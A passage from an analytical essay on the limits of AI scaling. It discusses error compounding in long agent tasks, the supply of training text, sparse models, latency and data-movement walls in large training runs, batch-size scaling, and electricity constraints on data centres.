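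None of this is settled. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that many theories rest on linear models, which work very differently from language models. Cagnetta and colleagues say theirs is the first theory to predict the exponents of a modern language model quantitatively, but it covers only the case where data are the limit.

The skills theory is the most encouraging for Hawkins's prediction of deeper patterns, because it implies that larger systems will do new things. But the new skills have to occur in the training data, and each is rarer than the last. Michaud and colleagues also treat the skills as independent, though they concede that some may depend on others, as the levels of a hierarchy do. A system might then learn a frequent skill late because that skill depends on a rare one.

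### One error in a thousand steps

Average loss measures one prediction at a time, but useful work often takes many steps in a row. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore be worth much more than they seem. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. It completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$, so the length it can complete with even odds is

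$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the model could now complete tasks ten times as long.

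This answers the complaint that gains in accuracy near 100 percent are too small to matter, but the power law still applies. Length is inversely proportional to the error rate. If the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss, a thousand times the compute would cut errors to 32 percent of their previous rate and only triple the length. The length would grow faster than that only if errors on the task fell faster than the average loss. This might happen if, for instance, a larger model mastered a skill completely while its predictions elsewhere barely improved.

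Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, with 32 billion, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning.

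Larger models lasted clearly more turns, even though smaller ones already did the first step almost perfectly. The gains didn't seem to shrink with size, but Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per model family, so they didn't try to fit a scaling law. The experiment shows that making a model larger can improve its reliability as well as its knowledge.

### Errors that cause more errors

The same experiment contradicts the assumption of independent errors. Accuracy fell from turn to turn, whereas with independent errors it should have stayed the same. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even with a perfect record, some models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the record, which shows that seeing earlier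 errors made models more likely to make new ones.

Larger models handled long texts better. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, some with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. But earlier errors still made them less accurate. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before each answer had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training steers models toward a correct result rather than a likely continuation of the text. They also noticed that these models didn't look back at their earlier answers.

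The figures of 69 and 693 steps show how errors multiply, but they don't predict how long a real model will last. A real model will fail sooner if it repeats its mistakes, and can go on for longer if it detects and corrects them.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. The research organisation METR gives AI agents software and research tasks, records how long people need for each one, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent's success rate would then have a half-life, and the tasks it could do with 80 percent reliability would be about a third as long as those it could do with 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths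 were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of about a quarter.

Human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would have given them a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but he warned that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same curve.

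By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It completes 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall with each hour, although it is constant for each kind of task.

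Repeated runs of the same task help show whether an agent fails at random or fails consistently on particular tasks. An agent that solves half the tasks of some length may have even odds on each, so two runs of a task would both succeed a quarter of the time. Or it may always solve one half of the tasks and never the other, so both runs would succeed half the time. According to a study that Zhao cites, repeated runs of a task in METR's data all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

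Zhao's analysis suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on for the five frontier models in METR's earlier data set. In the newer data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and the apparent rise could occur because human time is only a rough measure of difficulty.

The high agreement between runs matters for premise 3. It suggests that agents fail many long tasks because those tasks require something they can't do, not only because errors accumulate. Greater reliability won't help with such tasks unless the agent also gains the missing ability.

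### The stock of human text

A larger network needs more data, and the supply of human-written text is limited. A later revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, though the true figure could be between 130 and 2,100 trillion. It assumed that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of this text without much loss of quality, and that training on the same text repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much. These adjustments left the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

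The largest known training sets of the time had about 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single model would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends.

Nothing published by late 2026 refutes this forecast. In 2026, Korchinski and colleagues mentioned training sets of $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ tokens, which is between a fortieth and a quarter of the stock. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from those sizes, they would reach the limit between about 2028 and 2030. But the range is wide, and few developers say how much data they use.

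Developers could also get most of the improvement in average loss that the power law allows before using up the stock of text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, training on all of it would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, a thousand times their estimate for GPT-4. By the power law, such a model would have 32 percent of GPT-4's reducible loss. The shortage would matter much more for rare skills and specialised subjects, for which the web has few examples.

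Villalobos and colleagues consider several ways around the limit. Repeating data helps for a while, but the model learns less from each extra pass. According to a study they cite, the maximum gain is between 3 and 15 times the original amount, and reaching the upper figure would take many wasteful passes. Using private messages and closed platforms could raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

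Machines write much faster than people. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on model output can produce steadily less varied text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data have worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers (see the section on levels).

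A model could go further by learning from practice, using its users' messages, sensors or the results of experiments. Hawkins had a similar idea when he imagined machines with new senses. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to overcome the data shortage mainly through synthetic data, data from other fields and more efficient training, but they think models will probably have to learn from practice to surpass human knowledge of the real world. Practice takes time, though, and a larger network doesn't make an experiment run faster.

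### Networks that run only in part

So far, a larger network has also meant more computation for every token. Sparse models avoid this by using only part of the network at a time. The usual design, called a mixture of experts, divides part of each layer into many blocks, or experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so different tokens may go to different experts. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two, each token uses only 1/32 of that layer's expert parameters.

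Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much it can store, and its active parameters determine how much it computes for each token. AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base, the 2026 model mentioned in the previous section, has 80 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, as its name indicates. It needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary network of 3 billion parameters, which is less than 4 percent of what a fully active network of 80 billion would need. Running it still requires keeping all 80 billion in memory, because the router may select any of them.

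Comparing a network with the brain by total parameters alone can mislead. A sparse network can be made wider, with room for many rare facts, without doing more computation on each token. The extra width doesn't lengthen the chain of steps, because a token passes through the same number of layers whichever experts handle it.

The Chinchilla law doesn't predict how well a network with 80 billion parameters will perform when only 3 billion are active, because its constants come from networks that use all their parameters for every token. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the advantage of adding experts shrank as the models grew. They also note that all the models in that study were trained on the same number of tokens, which may have made the benefit look smaller than it is.

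### Size, training methods and longer reasoning

Frontier models have improved faster than the scaling law alone would suggest. In METR's early measurements, the length of task that the best agents could complete doubled every seven months. In January 2026, its *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. If an agent's failure rate is constant for each minute of a task, it must halve that rate to complete tasks twice as long.

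If failures fell in proportion to the reducible loss, halving them would take 64 times the compute. Training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year imply that compute grows roughly sixfold a year, so a 64-fold increase would take more than two years. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year, but each halving would still take about a year and a half. So either failures on tasks fall much faster than the average loss, or much of the progress came from something other than larger training runs.

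Experiments by Sinha and colleagues help separate the causes. In another version of the adding task, they gave the model many words at once and measured how many it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't add up four words without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, could add up over 100. The network hadn't grown, so the gain came from training and longer reasoning. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, couldn't get past six words when it had to answer directly.

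Among the reasoning models tested in 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean an accuracy of about 99.99 percent per step. Taking a majority vote among many attempts helped only a little, which fits the earlier finding that parallel work can't easily replace sequential steps. But the task is only addition, and doing well on it doesn't show that a model can manage a long project.

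Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025. If so, better methods made GPT-5 a leading model despite the smaller training effort. A larger network trained with the same methods might still have been better, but each answer would have cost more.

Outsiders can rarely check such explanations because developers publish few model sizes. Villalobos and colleagues therefore had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data on training sets, and could only infer rough figures from estimates of their compute. It may also be impossible to separate the contribution of size from that of training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that it already produces some of the time, so it can improve a larger model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, but not a smaller one that never solves it.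 To measure the contribution of size, a developer would have to give networks of several sizes the same data, the same reinforcement learning and the same number of reasoning tokens, and compare the length of the tasks each could finish.

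## Signal delay and data movement in large machines

Premise 4 is that engineers can build machines without the brain's limits. Signals in a computer travel millions of times faster than nerve impulses, so slow fibres don't restrict a computer's size as they do a brain's. But training a very large network takes an enormous number of chips, which must exchange data at every step, and each exchange takes several microseconds. This delay hardly matters now. According to one calculation, though, it would stop training runs from growing beyond about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the largest known run in 2024.

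### Half a second of machine time

Hawkins and Blakeslee called silicon a million times faster than neurons because they compared single components. The advantage is smaller when many chips work together on one network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, put the shortest time for one serial operation at about 9 microseconds. In that time, a group of GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks) multiplies a layer's inputs by its weights and exchanges the results. On the A100, a GPU made by Nvidia, even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds, because the chip needs time to start and finish the job. Network links add a delay of similar size. Half a second therefore has room for

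$$\frac{0.5\ \text{s}}{9\ \mu\text{s}} \approx 55{,}000\ \text{operations in a row}$$

Neurons can complete about 100 steps in the same time, so the machine can complete roughly 550 times as many. If one neuron does the work of five to eight network layers, the machine's advantage falls to between 70 and 110 times. A network of 100 blocks with two multiplications each could complete a pass in 1.8 milliseconds, while a signal may need about 20 milliseconds just to cross the human cortex.

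A single chip working on a short calculation avoids most of this overhead. Its clock ticks more than a billion times a second, which suits problems like Rule 110, whose steps must be done in order. The 9 microseconds apply when a step is too large for one chip.

### A machine the size of a dwarf planet

Some writers on superintelligence argue that a machine could be vastly larger than a brain and still work as a single unit, because its signals travel faster. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, since the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Signals in cables and optical fibres travel at about 0.7 times the speed of light, so a machine under the same limit could be 1,050 kilometres across, with more than a billion billion times the volume of a 60-centimetre brain.

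The arithmetic is correct, but 10 milliseconds is a short time only for a brain. A neuron can take about two steps while it waits for the reply, whereas a group of GPUs could perform 1,100 operations. In the 9 microseconds of one operation, a signal covers only

$$0.7 \times 300{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 9\ \mu\text{s} \approx 1.9\ \text{km}$$

If each operation needs results from the far side of the machine, a larger machine must spend most of its time waiting for them. The planet-sized machine could be as well coordinated as a brain or run its chips at full speed, but not both.

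Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this problem with a ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{time per step}}$$

A system with a high $S$ takes many steps while a signal crosses it. Sandberg gives the human brain a value of about 1, a microprocessor of the time between 0.001 and 0.01, and the Internet about 3. His figure for the brain assumes signals travel at 100 metres per second, but most fibres are at least ten times slower, so 10 may be closer for ordinary connections. For the machine the size of a dwarf planet, with steps of 9 microseconds, $S$ is about 560. With the same step time, a machine would have an $S$ of 1 if it were 1.9 kilometres across. Chips with steps of one nanosecond would have to fit within 21 centimetres.

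Sandberg gets around the problem by dividing the machine into modules. In a person, low-level circuits handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower systems step in to regulate them. A larger machine could extend this to more levels, each coordinating a wider area more slowly than the one below. Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down, so Hawkins and Blakeslee's global hierarchy is physically possible. But its highest levels would think no faster than a person. The design also works only if distant modules rarely need each other's results, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

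### Dividing one training run among many chips

Engineers most need many chips to work on one problem when they train a model. A finished model can answer each user on a small group of chips, but a training run has to update a single set of parameters millions of times. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide the training work among chips.

- Data: each group of GPUs holds a copy of the network and processes part of the batch, the data used for one update of the parameters. The groups then combine their gradients, and each copy makes the same update.
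- Width: several GPUs share one layer, with a block of its weights on each. They have to add up their partial results after a multiplication before the network can continue.
- Layers: different GPUs hold different layers and pass the results along, like stations on an assembly line.
- Experts: in a sparse network, different GPUs hold different experts, and each token travels to the GPU with the expert that the router has chosen.

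The list is complete for these networks because a single multiplication can be split only across the data or the width, and separate multiplications belong to different layers or different experts.

Dividing the layers creates a problem of its own. If ten groups of GPUs hold ten layers each and the whole batch goes through together, only one group is ever working. With $P$ groups and a batch cut into $m$ portions, the share of time a group spends idle is

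$$\frac{P-1}{P-1+m}$$

which gives 90 percent for one portion and 9 percent for 90 portions. A newer schedule removes the idle time altogether if there are at least $2P-1$ portions, but each portion of the batch is then smaller.

Small portions of work are a problem because they require more data movement per calculation. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows each takes $n^3$ multiplications, but the chip only has to read or write about $3n^2$ numbers. The H100, the newest GPU in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis, can do about 299 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. At one byte per number, the arithmetic and the data movement take equal time when $n$ is about 900. If engineers split the task into eight multiplications of tables with half as many rows, each has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. The GPU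 is then idle half the time because its memory can't supply data fast enough. The same delay occurs when data moves between GPUs, where the links are slower still.

### Why more chips become less useful

A larger run in the same three months needs more GPUs, and each gets a smaller piece of the work. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute and as many GPUs. By the usual token rule, parameters and data each grow tenfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from the Chinchilla models that the number of layers grows as parameters to the power 0.27, so the network becomes 1.9 times deeper and each layer's weight table 5.4 times larger. They assume that the useful batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6, or 2.2-fold. The work that can run in parallel therefore grows only about twelvefold, and each GPU's piece of a multiplication shrinks to about a ninth.

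To find the scale at which data movement begins to reduce efficiency, they simulated three-month runs on several generations of GPU and searched for the best way to divide each one. Their threshold was the point at which GPUs did less than 80 percent of the arithmetic that a single GPU can sustain. On the H100, this happened at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for ordinary networks and $7 \times 10^{28}$ for sparse ones. On the older A100, ordinary networks reached $3 \times 10^{28}$. A standard H100 system does arithmetic about three times as fast as an A100 system, but its links to other systems are only twice as fast, so faster chips don't automatically allow larger runs.

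The threshold was about 100 times the largest known training run in 2024. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach it in about three years if compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. It is also close to the $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP at which training would use up the stock of human text. A run at the threshold would need over a million H100 GPUs working at maximum speed for three months.

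Training can continue past the threshold, but less efficiently. If utilisation falls as the fourth root of the number of GPUs, as it can when engineers divide the work in four different ways, 16 times as many GPUs do only eight times as much work.

### The latency wall

Adding GPUs cannot shorten a chain of operations that have to run in sequence. The layers form one such chain, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, goes through them again in reverse. Successive updates form another, because each starts from the parameters that the previous update produced.

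Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the longest chain that fits into a training run. Their network has $L$ blocks with two multiplications each. A forward and a backward pass therefore take at least $4L$ operations in a row. If one operation takes $t_L$, each update takes at least

$$4L\,t_L$$

With 20 training tokens per parameter, a network with $N$ parameters needs $20N$ tokens. At $b$ tokens per batch, that means $20N/b$ updates, and the whole run takes at least

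$$\frac{20N}{b} \times 4L\,t_L = \frac{80\,N L\,t_L}{b}$$

The largest network that developers can train in a time $t_{\text{train}}$ therefore has

$$N = \frac{b}{L} \times \frac{t_{\text{train}}}{80\,t_L}$$

parameters. For a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks, three months and 9 microseconds, the result is about $4 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, and training takes about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. The run consists of 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each, or nearly 900 billion operations in a row.

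If we roughly equate parameters with synapses, this network would be about four times the size of a human cortex. If each of Kurzweil's trillion recognisers had as many connections as a recogniser in the brain, the system would have about $3 \times 10^{17}$ parameters, and training it with the same batch size and number of blocks would take about 190 years.

Depth is expensive here because extra layers lengthen every update. With twice as many blocks, the largest network has half the parameters and trains on half the tokens, so the largest run has a quarter of the compute:

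| Blocks | Largest network (parameters) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $9 \times 10^{14}$ | $9 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 100 | $4 \times 10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 200 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | $6 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 | $4 \times 10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{29}$ |

Looping the same layers also lengthens the chain. Reinforcement learning can lengthen it further, because a model has to write its answer one token at a time before the training program can score it. At 1.8 milliseconds per token, a 10,000-token answer takes at least 18 seconds. If each update waited for a new answer, three months would allow about 440,000 updates instead of 2.2 billion.

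A training run at the latency wall would leave most of its GPUs idle. To keep them all busy, each GPU has to process about $2L$ portions of the batch in turn, with two multiplications per portion on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. Each update then takes $12L$ successive operations instead of $4L$. As a result, the largest network that can be trained efficiently is a third of the size of the one at the wall, and its training run uses a ninth of the compute, about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP.

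Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. The size of the largest run depends on the squares of the delay, the batch size, the depth and the training time, so a threefold error in any one of them changes the result ninefold. Some of their simplifications are also optimistic, since they leave out most of the work of attention and assume that GPUs never fail.

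Today's training runs are far from the wall. When developers trained Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, each multiplication took about a millisecond because each GPU handled thousands of tokens at once, so a delay of 9 microseconds makes little difference. Money would probably run out before a run reached the wall, since even $10^{30}$ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. Text would probably run out first too, because the largest network in the calculation needs about 9 quadrillion tokens, over 20 times the estimated stock. The wall would therefore matter mainly for machines that learn from sensors or from data they generate themselves.

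### How large a batch can usefully be

The batch size is the least certain number in the formula. A batch ten times larger would allow a run with 100 times the compute, but only if the network still learned as much from each token.

A gradient is an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll. With a small batch, the estimate is noisy and more examples make it much better. With a large one, it already points in nearly the right direction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a 2018 approximation by McCandlish and colleagues for the improvement from one update:

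$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{noise}}/b}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement with an unlimited batch, and $b_{\text{noise}}$ depends on how noisy the gradient is. A batch of a tenth of $b_{\text{noise}}$ achieves 9 percent of the maximum improvement, a batch equal to $b_{\text{noise}}$ achieves 50 percent, and a batch of ten times $b_{\text{noise}}$ achieves 91 percent. The first tenfold increase multiplies progress per update by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8. The critical batch size, at which returns begin to fall off quickly, is about $b_{\text{noise}}$ in this approximation.

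The critical size grows during training because, as a model improves, its remaining errors become subtler and take more examples to detect. If $b_{\text{noise}}$ is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, it should grow as compute to the power 1/6. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this as their main assumption but also consider results from the developer DeepSeek that imply a power of 0.33. With the faster growth, utilisation in their simulation falls at $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP instead of $2 \times 10^{28}$. They thought the question deserved far more attention.

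Researchers have since studied it more. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier fit with a power of 0.47, in which the size of the network made little difference. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the data term of the Chinchilla law into two parts, one for the batch size $M$ and one for the number of updates $K$:

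$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{K^{\gamma}}$$

For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch means fewer updates, and the loss is lowest when the batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57. Large batches can't replace updates entirely, because the last term of the formula stays the same however large $M$ becomes. But when the formula was fitted to one large set of training runs, it gave an irreducible loss of almost zero, which can't be right for text.

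The result of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula is sensitive to these powers. The calculation here starts from a batch of 4 million tokens and a depth of 100 blocks at $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and lets data and depth grow as described above. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's own main assumption is that the growth of batch and the growth of depth cancel out.

| Source of the estimate | Batch grows as compute to the power | Latency wall (FLOP) |
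|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, main assumption | 0.17 | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |
| *Power Lines*, best batch | 0.19 | $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Earlier fit cited in *Power Lines*, critical batch | 0.24 | $2 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Schaipp, best batch | 0.28 | $5 \times 10^{34}$ |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | $3 \times 10^{36}$ |

All the later estimates lie above the main assumption, so the wall is probably further away than $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. How much further is unclear, because the estimates come from runs many orders of magnitude smaller (the fit with a power of 0.47 used a network of 302 million parameters), and a small error in the power has a very large effect over such a long extrapolation. The best batch size for a given number of tokens is also not quite the same as the critical batch size.

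Better training methods can raise the useful batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points in training and found a similar trend in networks with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then trained the smaller network with a batch that started small and grew as the critical size did. This run used 43 percent fewer updates than the original and reached a slightly lower loss. If the same saving were possible at the latency wall, the largest run could use three times as much compute.

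The largest useful batch also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. AdamW, long the usual choice, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a layer's whole table of weights together. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon works better with large batches. It describes a sparse network with 72 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens in batches of at least 25 million, which is twice the size used with AdamW and at least six times the 4 million in the latency calculation. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small network trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million, so even the largest was below the critical size. The fit with a power of 0.47 would have put the critical size at about 1.2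 million.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares optimizers tuned separately for each batch size, in runs of 1.7 billion tokens. The optimizer SOAP had the lowest loss for batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third place, with a loss 0.021 higher than that of another optimizer, Shampoo. A developer who chooses an optimizer by testing small batches may therefore choose the wrong one for a very large machine, and estimates of the critical batch size that rely on a single optimizer may be too low.

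### Faster links and flatter networks

Hardware can move the limits as well. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with delays ten times shorter, and H100s that were all connected by Nvidia's fastest links, which in a standard system join only eight GPUs. For ordinary networks, utilisation began to fall at these sizes:

| Change to the hardware | Training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | $2 \times 10^{28}$ |
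| Delays ten times shorter | $1 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Fastest links between all GPUs | $4 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Both | $5 \times 10^{31}$ |

Either improvement alone helps only a little, because the other problem soon becomes the limit. Together they allow runs more than a thousand times larger. Newer systems than the H100 can join more GPUs with the fastest links, so the first threshold has probably risen since 2024. The latency wall moves only if the delays shrink. A tenfold reduction would raise it a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology can reduce the delays further, since after a tenfold cut they would be only a few times longer than a GPU takes to read from its own memory.

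Developers could also make networks wider and shallower, but removing too many layers would raise the loss. In the earlier example, the network had a width-limited loss of 0.20 and a depth-limited loss of 0.10. With half the layers, a run at the wall could train twice as many parameters, so each layer could be twice as wide. The width-limited loss would fall to 0.10 and the depth-limited loss would rise to 0.20. The total would stay at 0.30, so the only gain would come from training on twice as much data. Halving the layers again would raise the total to 0.45. Performance might fall much more on a task that needs a long chain of steps.

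### Short links and long links

A larger brain has more neurons but needs more wiring between them. Similarly, dividing a network among more GPUs adds computing power but also increases the traffic between them. In both cases, the traffic grows faster than the useful work.

Brains and GPU clusters can both limit delays by keeping most communication local. GPUs that share a layer have to exchange results after nearly every multiplication, so they should be close together, like neurons in a column. Copies of the network that process different data only have to combine their gradients once per update. At the latency wall, an update takes 3.6 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel about 750 kilometres. The copies could therefore be in different cities without much added delay, if the links could carry hundreds of trillions of numbers per update.

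Looser coordination would reduce that traffic. If each site made several hundred updates on its own before the sites combined their results, even the delay across a planet would hardly matter. But each site would still have to make its updates in sequence, and the sites would learn less from each other while their copies diverged. Loose coordination therefore helps more with spreading a run over a larger area than with shortening the chain of updates.

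The machine has more room to improve than the brain. In the brain that Cochrane and colleagues describe, with 10,000 links per element, signals lose as much time at synapses as in fibres, so faster synapses alone could at most halve the delay. A signal crosses a hall 100 metres wide in only half a microsecond, while starting calculations and passing messages through the network equipment take up most of the 9 microseconds. Engineers can keep reducing that overhead for a long time before distance becomes the main obstacle. If they cut it tenfold, though, a signal could travel only about 190 metres during one operation, and the GPUs that share a layer would have to be well within that distance of each other, however much heat they gave off.

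## Energy, power and the limits set by physics

Packing chips closely together shortens signal delays but concentrates their heat, all of which comes from the electricity they use. At present efficiency, a three-month training run at the latency wall would need about five times as much power as the United States generates. Electricity will therefore limit the size of machines long before signal delay does, unless chips become far more efficient. Physics allows much greater efficiency, but chips of the present kind can probably achieve only a small part of the possible improvement.

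### As much power as fifty million brains

A human brain runs on roughly 15 to 20 watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The site can draw as much power as 50 to 70 million brains, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates leave out cooling, and a site doesn't always run at full capacity.

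How large a training run this power allows depends on how much arithmetic a machine does per joule. In 2024 Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips with 27 megawatts of capacity. The run took 72 days and $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* That comes to about $2.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per joule, with the chips working at about 40 percent of their top speed.

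Newer machines do better. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, when complete, will have the computing power of 1.82 million H100s on 1,531 megawatts, or $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per joule at top speed with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double that, and running at 40 percent of top speed would bring it back to about $10^{12}$. At this efficiency, three months at New Carlisle yield

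$$1.04\times10^{9}\ \text{W} \times 7.9\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/J} \approx 8\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Larger runs need proportionally more power:

| Training run (FLOP) | What happens at this size | Power for three months |
|---|---|---|
| $8 \times 10^{27}$ | Uses all of New Carlisle | 1 GW |
| $2 \times 10^{28}$ | Data movement begins to reduce efficiency | 2.5 GW |
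| $5 \times 10^{28}$ | Uses up the stock of human text | 6.4 GW |
| $2 \times 10^{29}$ | Reaches Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | 25 GW |
| $2 \times 10^{31}$ | Reaches the latency wall | 2,500 GW |

American power stations generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. Only the first run in the table is possible at a single site today, but the next two need at most about six times as much power. Electricity, data movement and text could therefore all become obstacles within a few years of each other.

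### Getting connected

Electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 worth of electricity in five years. Developers could pay much more for power, but they often can't get it where and when they want it. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is delivering it.

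Data centres' demand for power has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000 and the grid by 2 percent, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden reported by Arshad (2026) in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. The growth rates differ by a factor of about ten, which TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* wrongly treats as demand exceeding supply tenfold. Data centres accounted for only about 5 percent of the grid in 2025, up from 0.1 percent in 2000.

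Some regions are already short of power. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, faces a shortfall of about 6.8 gigawatts, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. Large data centres must be studied before they connect, and in November 2026 PJM proposed cutting that study from two years to one. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that applications under the new process would not open until late 2027. PJM expects its peak load to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres.

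In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), Rystad Energy counts 300 gigawatts of data-centre capacity announced for 2027 to 2030 in the United States, and expects companies to complete 121. In Texas, the grid operator has approved no new connections for large data centres since August 2026, pending an audit. But Rystad Energy thinks slow construction delays far more capacity than such pauses do. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also reports shortages of skilled labour and equipment.

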